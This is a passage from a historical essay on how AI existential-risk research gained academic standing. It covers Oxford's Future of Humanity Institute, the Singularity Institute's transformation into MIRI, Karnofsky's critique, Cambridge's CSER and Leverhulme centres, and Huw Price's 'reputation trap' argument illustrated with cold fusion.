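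Bostrom heard about the plan from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement. Ough reports that Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. Staff later said that Oxford seated Bostrom with Martin at a dinner and that Martin was "blown away". Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough to employ a few people for three years.

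The money came through a new school named after Martin, which paid for several institutes, but FHI was based in the Faculty of Philosophy. It shared an office building, Littlegate House, with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, whose philosophers also wrote about enhancement. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, is surprised that the institute ever started. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) explains that academic funders like research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI had none of these. He warns that his history is an insider's and will be biased, but this point hardly flatters the institute. Martin, who was rich, thought the subject important, and the university accepted his money. Neither Sandberg nor Ough describes a panel of scholars comparing existential risk with rival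 subjects and choosing it.

### An Extropian becomes an Oxford researcher

Sandberg interviewed at Oxford in July 2005. Since finishing his doctorate, he had worked on an exhibition that explained the brain to everyone "from kindergarten kids to professors". He explained some neuroscience to the faculty members interviewing him in the philosophers' Ryle room and told them he could also design websites. They hired him, and he started in January 2006. He and Bostrom both lodged in a house belonging to Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time.

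Sandberg could pursue the same interests after his appointment. In May 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole-brain emulation, which the Extropians had called uploading, and the next year he and Bostrom published a "roadmap" of the advances in scanning and computing that emulation would need. Neuroscientists and computer engineers could now discuss the idea at an Oxford college and cite the result as an Oxford report. But the roadmap was one of the institute's own technical reports, so Oxford's name on the cover did not mean that a journal had refereed it.

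Other Extropian regulars also worked with FHI. Robin Hanson became a research associate while keeping his post at George Mason University, and Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, joined in 2011. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another regular, remained at the Singularity Institute.

### What the university supplied

The first benefit of Bostrom's Oxford post was a title and an address. An editor or civil servant who knew nothing about him could see that Oxford employed him to think about the future, and that was often enough to get a letter answered. The post was little evidence that he was right, since Oxford employs many people who contradict one another and does not check their conclusions before they publish.

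The titles had some value as evidence because hiring panels included members of outside faculties, so a candidate had to convince scholars with no stake in existential risk. Passing such a panel showed that someone could do academic work, but not that they could forecast the effects of machines that did not exist. The panels also kept people out. Sandberg complains that FHI found it practically impossible to hire anyone without a conventional background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university, and nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, would have stood little chance of being hired.

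Being part of a university also made the institute eligible for research grants. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union paid for ENHANCE, a project on the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre formed its Oxford branch and studied cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and other ways to improve memory, attention and reasoning. A private club of transhumanists would probably not have received a grant to study the same questions. Sandberg describes a bargain in which the staff produced the reports the EU had paid for and kept some protected time for the questions they cared about most.

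According to Sandberg, FHI never had trouble interesting the public, and its staff often worried that they were getting too much press coverage, because it took up time and spread misunderstandings. In 1995 the *Observer* had called the Extropians a Californian cult. The *Express*, a British tabloid, later ran a headline that attributed fears of human extinction to an "Oxford boffin", slang for a scientist, and left out the scientist's name, evidently because the university was what made the story worth printing.

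### Yudkowsky among the scientists

People Oxford did not employ could also benefit from its standing. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Martin Rees wrote the foreword, Richard Posner contributed a chapter on public policy, and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek wrote about dangers from physics experiments. Other specialists covered volcanoes, comets, pandemics and nuclear war. Hanson and the transhumanist James Hughes each wrote a chapter, and Yudkowsky wrote two.

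In one of them, Yudkowsky used well-known psychology experiments to explain why people misjudge disasters. In his chapter on AI, he warned readers not to assume that an artificial mind would resemble a human one. He illustrated the danger of misdirected learning with a story about an army that trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The program did perfectly in tests but failed in use, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but engineers have since documented many real systems that learned the wrong lesson from their training.

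The title helped bring these people together. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk had made it hard to avoid the question of whether humanity should become posthuman, but a volcanologist can write about global catastrophic risk without any opinion on it. The book also put very different kinds of evidence side by side. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt from the deposits they left behind, whereas in 2008 there was no comparable record for superintelligent machines. It would have been a mistake to give the AI chapter the same confidence as the volcano chapter because Oxford University Press published both, or to ignore Yudkowsky's argument because he had no degree.

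FHI held a conference on the same theme that year, with James Martin in the audience. Sandberg considers it a milestone in building an academic community around these risks. AI was only one of several topics. Yudkowsky spoke, and met people he was unlikely to meet on a mailing list. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough likewise credits an FHI workshop with bringing together thinkers who had been working apart.

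Bostrom and Yudkowsky then wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. It opened with a bank whose lending program turns out to discriminate by race, a problem any ethicist could recognise, and discussed superintelligence only at the end. The chapter was circulating by 2011, and the Future of Humanity Institute's publication list dates the printed version to 2014. Ough sees the co-authorship as the moment when Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia. Yudkowsky still had no university post, so his new standing depended on people inside academia continuing to invite him.

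### Writing papers that other academics could recognise

For its first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg remembers that they "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", meaning papers that scholars in established fields would recognise as contributions. They sometimes worked on less important topics to pay the bills and fit in. Someone at FHI wrote online that without unrestricted money "we have to chase academic funding pots", and worried that private donors would then hold the less relevant papers against the institute.

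Much of this early work concerned human enhancement, including an article by Sandberg and Savulescu on whether couples might use drugs to stay in love. A more influential paper came from Bostrom and Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who later helped to found effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In 2006 they proposed the "reversal test" in *Ethics*, a leading philosophy journal:

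1. Someone objects that raising human intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would make things better.
3. If the person thinks that a change in either direction would be bad, they are implying that the present level is about the best possible.
4. They should then explain why it happens to be so well placed. If they cannot, they may simply be attached to the way things are.

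The test does not prove that enhancement is good, since an objector may have an answer at the fourth step, such as the disruption to a society built around people as they are. But a critic of transhumanism could use and debate it without joining the movement. The Extropians had defended enhancement for years, mostly to one another, and Bostrom and Ord turned part of that defence into a question that bioethicists felt obliged to answer.

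The institute was very productive by ordinary measures. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it counted 40 journal papers, with another 32 in preparation, plus 43 other articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations. That is nearly two journal papers a month from a group of about four, so the total probably includes work that people had begun before they arrived. The count also doesn't show how many of the papers concerned the future of humanity, and Sandberg admits that a fair amount of the research served to fulfil grants.

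Some of the best early papers concerned catastrophe, and they show what academic discipline could add. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark considered in *Nature* whether some process in physics might suddenly destroy the Earth. The planet's survival for more than four billion years was less reassuring than people had assumed, because nobody could be here to observe a planet that had not survived. This is an observation selection effect, a subject in which Bostrom was an expert. He and Tegmark looked instead at when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, because few later ones would last long enough to produce anyone. The Earth formed fairly late, so the disasters must be rare, probably happening less than once in a billion years.

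In *Probing the Improbable* (2010) Ord, Sandberg and the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand asked how far to trust a scientific report that puts the chance of a disaster extremely low. The report may contain a mistake, so the true chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the report is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, their report could still be wrong. Suppose one such report in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand. The chance that the report is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million, a thousand times the published risk. Checking the reasoning would therefore do more good than calculating the risk more precisely. Anyone who is nearly certain of a catastrophe should also be less confident,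 because the argument for catastrophe may be flawed too.

None of these papers depended on the claim that AI might kill everyone. FHI's members had discussed that danger for years and it was among their greatest worries, but Sandberg says it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research". That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its AI chapter outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). By then the institute had spent several years earning a reputation in other subjects.

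### Funding, mission statements and a poem

Sandberg attributes 60 percent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20 percent to private donors and 20 percent to Amlin, a reinsurance company. The school gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. Amlin paid £0.9 million from 2013 to 2016 for a study of whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe models might fail together. Private gifts brought the total to about £4.4 million, or roughly £400,000 a year.

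That division leaves out ENHANCE, so it understates public funding. Even so, most of the institute's income came from one man's gift. Experts help choose who wins competitive research grants, so winning one is usually some evidence of what other experts think of a project. FHI's funding was much weaker evidence of this. Its affiliation was evidence that Oxford found the staff competent, but only weak evidence that Oxford's scholars thought existential risk was a good subject.

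The institute also began to describe itself more cautiously. On its first website, in October 2005, it said it wanted to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects", and that it would study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". By October 2007 it said only that technology might "affect the human condition in fundamental ways". A year later its mission no longer mentioned technology or changes to human beings. It was now "to bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity", which Sandberg calls blander. By 2011 the institute was confident enough to call itself the leading research centre on such questions.

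A suspicious reader could see these revisions as an attempt to hide transhumanism, but they also fit the institute's widening interests. By 2010 its staff had decided that enhancement mattered less than catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom kept defending his old views under his own name, and his essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader*, which Max More co-edited in 2013.

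Bostrom was frank about how Oxford's setting helped him. In his 2018 poem "FHI at Oxford", the institute is "a misfit prodigy", a don in tweed by day and a superhero by night. He asks why the institute should not be at Oxford, where "our spandex costumes / blend in with the scholarly gowns" and the staff's unusual tastes are "shielded from ridicule". The advantage he describes was real, although the poem is a joke written long after the institute's founding and is poor evidence of anyone's plan in 2005. At a university whose members still wear gowns to examinations, a few more eccentric people attract little notice, and others may listen to an odd idea long enough to judge it.

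### The Oxford blog that built an audience

In November 2006 FHI started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality and the future that had no referees, hiring panels or grant reports. Hanson and Yudkowsky were its main writers. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for long periods, mostly about how people reason badly and how they could reason better. His followers call the collected essays the Sequences.

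In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used the blog to resume a debate Hanson had organised ten years earlier, over whether one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else. In his opening post, "Fund UberTool?", Hanson pointed out that companies already use tools to improve other tools, and that this can form a loop in which better machines help design still better machines. He then imagined a firm that promised to improve a whole loop in private until it could take over the economy. He argued that investors would be right to doubt it, because useful inventions leak out and firms gain by trading with one another. If AI is like other tools, no single project should get far ahead of the rest.

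Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the most important difference, which was that an AI that rewrote itself would improve the inventor, whereas earlier tools had improved without changing the human brains that used them. Neither changed the other's mind. Centuries of economic history supported Hanson's view, but that history included no inventor that could redesign its own intelligence, so it could not settle whether such an AI would be an exception.

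*Overcoming Bias*, FHI's least academic project, later became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky's readers moved to LessWrong, a new forum that grew out of the blog, and the Singularity Institute found recruits and donors there. FHI had thus helped to build an audience for an organisation outside any university.

### The same argument without a university

The Singularity Institute's 2009 budget of $541,080 was not much smaller than FHI's average of about £400,000 a year, but the institute had none of the advantages of belonging to a university. It had to find its own audience, which it did partly through the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference it ran from 2006 to 2012. Speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, who attracted attention but did not obviously share the institute's fears.

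The Summit also attracted David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind. He wrote an article arguing that philosophers should take an intelligence explosion seriously, and an academic journal printed 26 commentaries on it. Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity*. An outside organisation could evidently get its questions into a journal by interesting someone who was already a professor. But the discussion was then between Chalmers and his commentators, and philosophers could follow all of it without forming an opinion of the Singularity Institute.

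In September 2011 Kaj Sotala, who was deciding where to donate, compared the two organisations' results in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. FHI had published a report of its achievements for those years, but the Singularity Institute had not, so Sotala assembled most of the institute's list from its blog. Universities and their funders insist on such reports, and FHI's gave a potential donor something to check.

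The people who ran the two organisations saw them as complementary. FHI could more easily attract postdoctoral researchers and get officials to listen, while the Singularity Institute could hire anyone it liked and pursue ideas that would have embarrassed a university department. But this division of labour made it hard for the Singularity Institute to answer outsiders who asked how to judge the quality of its work.

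### Karnofsky's criticism

Holden Karnofsky was the outsider who asked most persistently. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities whose results justify a donation. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong choice for donors.

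When Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff in February 2011, he asked which respected people supported them. In the notes, which GiveWell published, he says that he saw little he would call "impressive", such as patents or publications, and that the publications they had were in philosophy, "which is of questionable relevance in my view". By that standard, many of FHI's forty papers would also have counted for little. Karnofsky wanted signs of skill in building or understanding technology, which an Oxford philosophy department could not supply. He conceded that he had seen few decisive answers to the institute's arguments, but suspected that the people best qualified to answer them were ignoring them.

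The institute's president, Michael Vassar, did value recognised names. According to Karnofsky's notes, Vassar planned a "blue-ribbon panel of recognizable experts" to work out what science had established about subjects such as diet. The panel might have been useful, but it would not have reassured anyone about AI.

An endorsement of the kind Karnofsky wanted had come a month earlier, at an FHI conference in Oxford. Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on general AI, told AI developers there that they should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and donor, quotes the remark in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), the published record of a conversation between the two men. Karnofsky was not satisfied with a single conference remark passed on by a supporter.

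In May 2012 Karnofsky wrote a long essay explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and posted it on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. He thought reducing existential risk was a fairly promising cause, but that giving the institute money at that point would probably do its mission more harm than good.

Karnofsky argued first that the institute's plan was dangerous. If the institute built an all-powerful machine with a goal it believed to be safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and this one would have to work the first time. Even after decades of practice, experts in cryptography still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong.

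Karnofsky thought programmers could instead build even a very advanced AI as a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide what to do. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone because it would not be trying to bring anything about, and he was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

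That complaint applied to Oxford as well. The Singularity Institute had cited a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on "oracle" AI, a machine that only answers questions. Karnofsky objected that they too seemed to take for granted that such a machine would be an agent locked in a box. The paper came from FHI and appeared in the academic journal *Minds and Machines*, so if he was right, the assumption had gone unexamined at both the university and the journal.

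Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation had no such parallel at FHI. Supporters reposted that part of the essay for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. He wrote that the staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had achieved little to show it, and that they tended to blame other people's poor reasoning when their arguments failed to persuade. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the organisation, more than a fifth of that year's budget, which suggested poor hiring or controls.

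He also distrusted their most famous supporters. After watching Kurzweil and Thiel speak at Summits, he thought both disagreed with the institute about the danger. If he was right, their support was weak evidence for the institute's view.

### The replies and the new name

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in 2011, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in print. In the comments on the published version, Muehlhauser wrote that he had telephoned the institute's official advisers when he took over, and that most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky commented that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

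He conceded less about tools. He thought a flaw in the mathematics of an advanced AI would be about as dangerous whether its designers called it a tool or an agent, though he did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer. A systems administrator raised a more practical difficulty. When he wrote a program that reliably gave good answers, he soon let it act on them without asking him, because approving every step wasted his time. Karnofsky was right that useful AI could begin as a tool, but the administrator better understood why people would not keep it that way. AI companies have since done much the same as he did, turning chatbots that answered questions into agents that carry out tasks.

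By the end of 2012 the institute was giving up much of what had made it look like a movement. It had already passed its rationality training to a new organisation. In December it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate business-education company, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

The announcement from MIRI (2013) shows how deliberately its staff chose the new name. In their market research, researchers had told them that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The staff noted that universities usually chose very general names, and their examples included Stanford's AI laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute and Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study. They considered it an advantage that the new name did not explain what they did.

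In February MIRI (2013) announced a redesigned website to go with a shift away from "movement-building". Timelines reports that people later credited Muehlhauser with making the institute more professional and improving its relations with AI researchers. MIRI could copy the name and habits of a university department, but it had no degrees to award and no outside faculty on its hiring panels, so mathematicians who wanted to judge it would have to read its mathematics.

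MIRI's staff turned to workshops and technical papers. In October 2013, Karnofsky was still questioning Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about their plans, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Paul Christiano, a young researcher, was developing a result in mathematical logic from a workshop the previous November. Yudkowsky next planned to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, and he thought he might post the first draft on Facebook.

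## 2012 to 2016: the Cambridge institutes and the problem of a poor reputation

In the summer of 2011 Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supported Yudkowsky's institute, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price. Price had taught in Sydney and was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge. He later described the conversation to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn helped to found. When Price asked what Tallinn did these days, Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the dangers of AI seriously. He thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer.

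Price already knew the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) that he had never before met anyone who found it as pressing as Tallinn did, and certainly nobody so down-to-earth from the computer industry. Tallinn got a hearing because he was a successful engineer, although building Skype had taught him little about machines more intelligent than people. Two years after the taxi ride, Price wrote that he had yet to see a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been.

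In Cambridge, Price already knew Martin Rees, who was master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society, and had published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn, who were both worried but moved in different circles. When he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for Skype, which kept them in touch with distant grandchildren.

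The three began planning a research centre in spring 2012. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, remembers warning Rees that people regarded some of the topics they had in mind as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be neglected because of their reputation. They decided the centre should act as a "reputational counterweight". It would use Cambridge's name, and those of distinguished supporters, to make neglected subjects more respectable, and then help work out which of them mattered.

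Price wrote that account ten years later, when he had a theory of reputation to defend, but the founders were just as open about it at the time. In their launch statement, they proposed to devote a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of the "reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", to human survival. In the university's announcement, Price asked what better place there could be to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve".

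Bostrom's institute had also benefited from its university's name, but one of the Cambridge founders' purposes was to lend their university's name to the study of AI risk. Outsiders find a university's reputation useful because its members have usually examined a subject before they vouch for it, whereas the founders wanted to make this subject respectable first. Price argued that nobody competent would examine it until it had some respectability.

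### A launch without an institute

The public heard about the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012, when it was little more than a name and a website. The university's announcement said three people had "come together to propose a new centre", and Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, also called it "proposed". Many newspapers were less careful, and one headline announced that a "Terminator centre" was to open at Cambridge. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, collected this and other headlines, which usually appeared above a picture of a red-eyed robot head.

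Another headline read, "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". It came from a remark Tallinn had made about his own chances. In the university's account, he felt that way only "in his pessimistic moments", and Price, who repeated the remark, did not share the estimate. The newspaper presented it as a fact about everyone, apparently on Cambridge's authority.

The Oxford post blamed a "silliness heuristic", the habit of judging from a message's surface whether it is worth considering. Most people who dismiss a claim this way never find out what experts think of it. The founders' good credentials did not protect them from this habit, and even made mocking them funnier. *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University*, published in The Hooded Utilitarian, was an open letter to them from an English professor who studies superheroes. The professor listed their degrees, their hundreds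 of essays and Skype, and said it was rare to find people willing to look sillier than a superhero scholar.

Scientists were evidently less put off by the subject than headline writers were. By the following summer CSER's advisers included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Karnofsky had complained in May 2012 that the Singularity Institute had few impressive supporters. CSER had impressive supporters before it had a research team. Their support was good evidence that eminent people thought the subject deserved study, but it could not show whether CSER's research was any good, because there was none yet.

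For nine months after the launch, CSER had neither premises nor long-term funding. Price asked Oxford for help, and in January 2013 the two groups applied together to the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it. The application got through two rounds of selection. Meanwhile, a Cambridge centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities agreed to house CSER, and Tallinn gave enough money to start it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI, became acting manager, and Tallinn's donation paid Oxford for part of his time. He later became executive director.

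The university's submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research, nevertheless dates CSER's founding to November 2012. The press launch was that month, well before anyone worked at the centre.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which Coyne and other critics distrusted for its interest in religion, funded CSER's main research project, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, with a grant awarded in about 2015. One of the project's five parts was a study of reputation. In its application, CSER argued that science is bad at "casting its net widely", and that although it usually sorts good unconventional ideas from bad ones in the end, the delay could be extremely harmful when the idea is a warning.

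### The Leverhulme Centre

A much larger grant followed in December 2015. The University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* (2015) announced £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a new centre to study the opportunities and challenges AI presents to humanity. By Sandberg's figures, FHI had raised less than half that amount in its first eleven years. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence started in 2016, and Price was its academic director until 2021.

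The centre's name contained neither "existential" nor "risk". Price says that the centre deliberately covered both the present and distant effects of AI, so a researcher who studied biased lending software could work there without having an opinion on human extinction. This made it easier to recruit from established fields. Because the centre's scope was so broad, the £10 million is evidence of how seriously a large British funder took AI in general, but not much evidence of what the funder thought of the argument that AI might kill everyone.

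### The reputation trap

Price had made his own case for concern in the *New York Times* in January 2013. Human intelligence lets us control our environment better than any other species, he argued, but it is an accident of biology. It has hardly changed for thousands of years and is limited by such things as the size of the birth canal. Machines, he said, do not have the same limits. He asked readers who doubted that machines could ever match us whether machines could match a fish or an early mammal. If they drew a line at some stage, he asked what happened next in biology that machines could not reproduce.

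None of this showed that superhuman machines would be hostile or were coming soon, and he did not claim it did. He wrote that he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would survive the machines' arrival in reasonable shape, and that this was cause enough for concern. He was asking the optimists to prove their case. In a 2015 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, he used an example from physics to explain why he thought scientists so often asked the pessimists to prove theirs instead.

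In 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a news conference that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had loaded the metal palladium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could give. Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most of them failed, and within months "cold fusion" had become a byword for bad science. A few researchers carried on and reported positive results. Price thought that other scientists ignored these results because the subject was in a "reputation trap". His argument runs as follows:

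1. Scientists use reputation to decide what to ignore. They cannot check everything, and the method usually works.
2. A sufficiently bad reputation is contagious. Anyone who approaches the subject with an open mind risks losing standing too.
3. Capable people therefore stay away, and outsiders discount whatever the remaining researchers find. The subject stays disreputable whether or not its claims are true.
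4. Normally this does limited harm, because good ideas win in the end. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren met with ridicule when they said that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize.
5. In a few cases wrongly dismissing an idea could be disastrous, while looking into it would cost little.
6. In those cases scientists should investigate even unlikely claims, and institutions should protect the people who do so.

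The argument weakens one reason for thinking a disreputable claim false, that respectable scientists don't discuss it, but it does not make the claim more likely to be true. In 2012 a student could see that few computer scientists wrote about extinction, but could not easily tell whether the others had examined the idea and rejected it or had avoided it.

Price's interest in cold fusion began with a bet about how much reputation should count in judging a claim. In 2011 a team of physicists in Italy reported particles travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer with a chequered past, said he had a working cold-fusion reactor. A physicist friend found the particles more believable because respectable scientists had reported them. Price found Rossi's claim more believable because it broke no fundamental law, and they bet a dinner on it. The faster-than-light result turned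 out to be caused by a badly connected optical cable. Rossi's claim did not hold up either, and Price later conceded that there was evidence Rossi had been dishonest.

Cold fusion is an awkward analogy for AI risk. Physicists gave up on cold fusion after testing it in many laboratories, whereas nobody had run experiments on superintelligence and found it safe, so there was less reason to treat the AI question as settled. But a physicist can learn something about cold fusion with a palladium cell and a good thermometer, while in 2012 it was much less clear how a researcher could find out whether a machine that did not exist would be dangerous.

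Currie, a philosopher at CSER, offered an explanation based on scientists' incentives rather than fear of ridicule. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through possibilities close to what is already known, from "hot" ones, which jump to distant possibilities. He argues that scientists' incentives favour cold searches, but that existential risks are so unfamiliar and complex that they call for hot ones. If he is right, Cambridge's reputation could not solve the problem alone, because young researchers would also need jobs that did not depend on steadily producing safe results.

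### When a warning is worth checking

Price's fifth and sixth steps are a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is correct, *C* the cost of checking it, and *L* the loss that checking would avert if it is correct. On average, checking pays when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam has a hidden crack. An inspection would cost £200,000 and finding a crack would save £400 million, so the inspection is worthwhile if the chance of a crack is more than one in 2,000. An owner who is 99.9 percent sure that the engineer is wrong should still pay, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving £400 million is worth £400,000. If finding a crack would save only £1 million, the chance would have to exceed 20 percent, and the same owner could reasonably ignore the warning.

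The engineer's reputation affects only *p*. If he has raised false alarms before, the owner has good reason to lower the estimate, but ignoring the warning is justified only if the estimate falls below one in 2,000. People who say "I wouldn't trust him" rarely mean that the chance he is right is that low.

People who use this kind of argument often forget that *L* is only the part of the loss that checking would prevent. If inspectors find one in ten hidden cracks, inspecting a cracked dam saves £40 million on average. The chance of a crack then has to exceed one in 200 to justify the inspection, and the doubtful owner should keep the money. The low chance of success was probably also the best reason for hesitating over AI research in 2012. Someone could accept that superintelligence might be lethal and still doubt that a few academics in Cambridge would discover anything, perhaps decades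 ahead, that made it safer.

The rule also cannot separate serious warnings from far-fetched ones when the possible loss is enormous. Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. By that figure, a $10 million research programme that would prevent extinction is worth funding if the chance of the danger is more than one in 60 million. Nobody can tell by judgement whether the chance of a novel danger is one in ten million or one in a billion.

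### Coyne's objections and Price's replies

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied to Price's *Aeon* essay within weeks, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Coyne 2015). He deferred to physicists on the physics but thought they had rejected cold fusion for good reasons. Too many people had tried and failed to reproduce it, and nobody had detected the gamma rays that, as he understood it, fusion must produce. He also denied that scientists had a motive to ignore cold fusion, since the first person to confirm it would win a Nobel Prize and give the world a safe source of energy.

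Price had already answered the point about replication in his essay. A failed experiment can only justify a provisional conclusion, so it is circular to ignore later successes because earlier attempts failed. The point about the Nobel Prize is harder for him to answer, but the prize goes only to people who succeed. A young physicist would have to risk a career on what was probably a false hope, and would get nothing for a careful negative result.

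Google later spent about $10 million on cold-fusion research at several universities, and in 2019 the team reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of the effect. This supports Coyne's view of the physics, but the team had thought the search worthwhile for Price's reason, that the world badly needed clean energy. It also took a very rich company to make the subject professionally safe for the scientists involved. A US Navy scientist who followed Google's lead said that others had considered such work "a career ender".

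Coyne's other complaint was that for every neglected Galileo there are vast numbers of cranks who think they are Galileo. Both are rejected and ridiculed, so this treatment doesn't prove whether someone is right. Price himself was sometimes too quick to see the trap at work, and rejections can't test his theory if they are all taken to confirm it. When a physicist vetoed his essay for an anthology of Australian science writing, he took it as another example, but the physicist may just have thought the essay was wrong.

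Price suggested telling the cases apart by asking people who know the subject and have looked at the evidence. In 2004 the US Department of Energy had 18 reviewers examine cold fusion, and a third of them found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. Price thought a 5 percent chance was enough to justify serious attention, and that his critics could not be sure the chance was lower without studying the evidence. Most cranks could not point to a panel like that, and in 2012 neither could the people who worried about AI.

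The most practical objection came from one of Coyne's readers, who said that funders always have more ideas than money and must consider a proposal's chance of success as well as its possible reward. Suppose a thousand engineers each report a crack in a different dam, each report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and the other figures are unchanged. Every inspection is worth paying for, but together they cost £200 million. An owner with £10 million can afford only 50 and has no way of choosing which.

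In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) applies his principle to AI. Because time and money are limited, he recommends studying the near and distant risks of AI together, which would waste less. He also borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's example of emergency-room doctors, who accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse than investigating indigestion. The comparison is helpful, but those doctors know roughly how common heart attacks are and have good tests for them. Price's principle is a strong reason for somebody to examine a strange warning, which was probably enough to justify a centre as small as CSER, but it is a much weaker guide to how many people should do so.

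Price lost a good deal by defending cold fusion. Several critics bet against him, at long odds, that neither Rossi nor a rival inventor in California would have fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. Some of these critics belonged to Silicon Valley's rationalist community, which had formed around Yudkowsky's writings. They had complained that others dismissed AI risk without a hearing, but were now confidently dismissing another unpopular idea. In 2019 three physicists judged that the critics had won. Price says the judges were more sympathetic to his weaker claim, that the subject deserved attention.

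Price did not always keep to that weaker claim. In 2022 he put the chance that a Japanese company had devices producing unexplained nuclear heat at 80 percent or more, though his argument needed only 5 percent. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025) returns to cold fusion as a case of scientists policing the boundaries of their field. A reader can accept the argument about neglected risks and still think that Price misjudged cold fusion, his favourite example.

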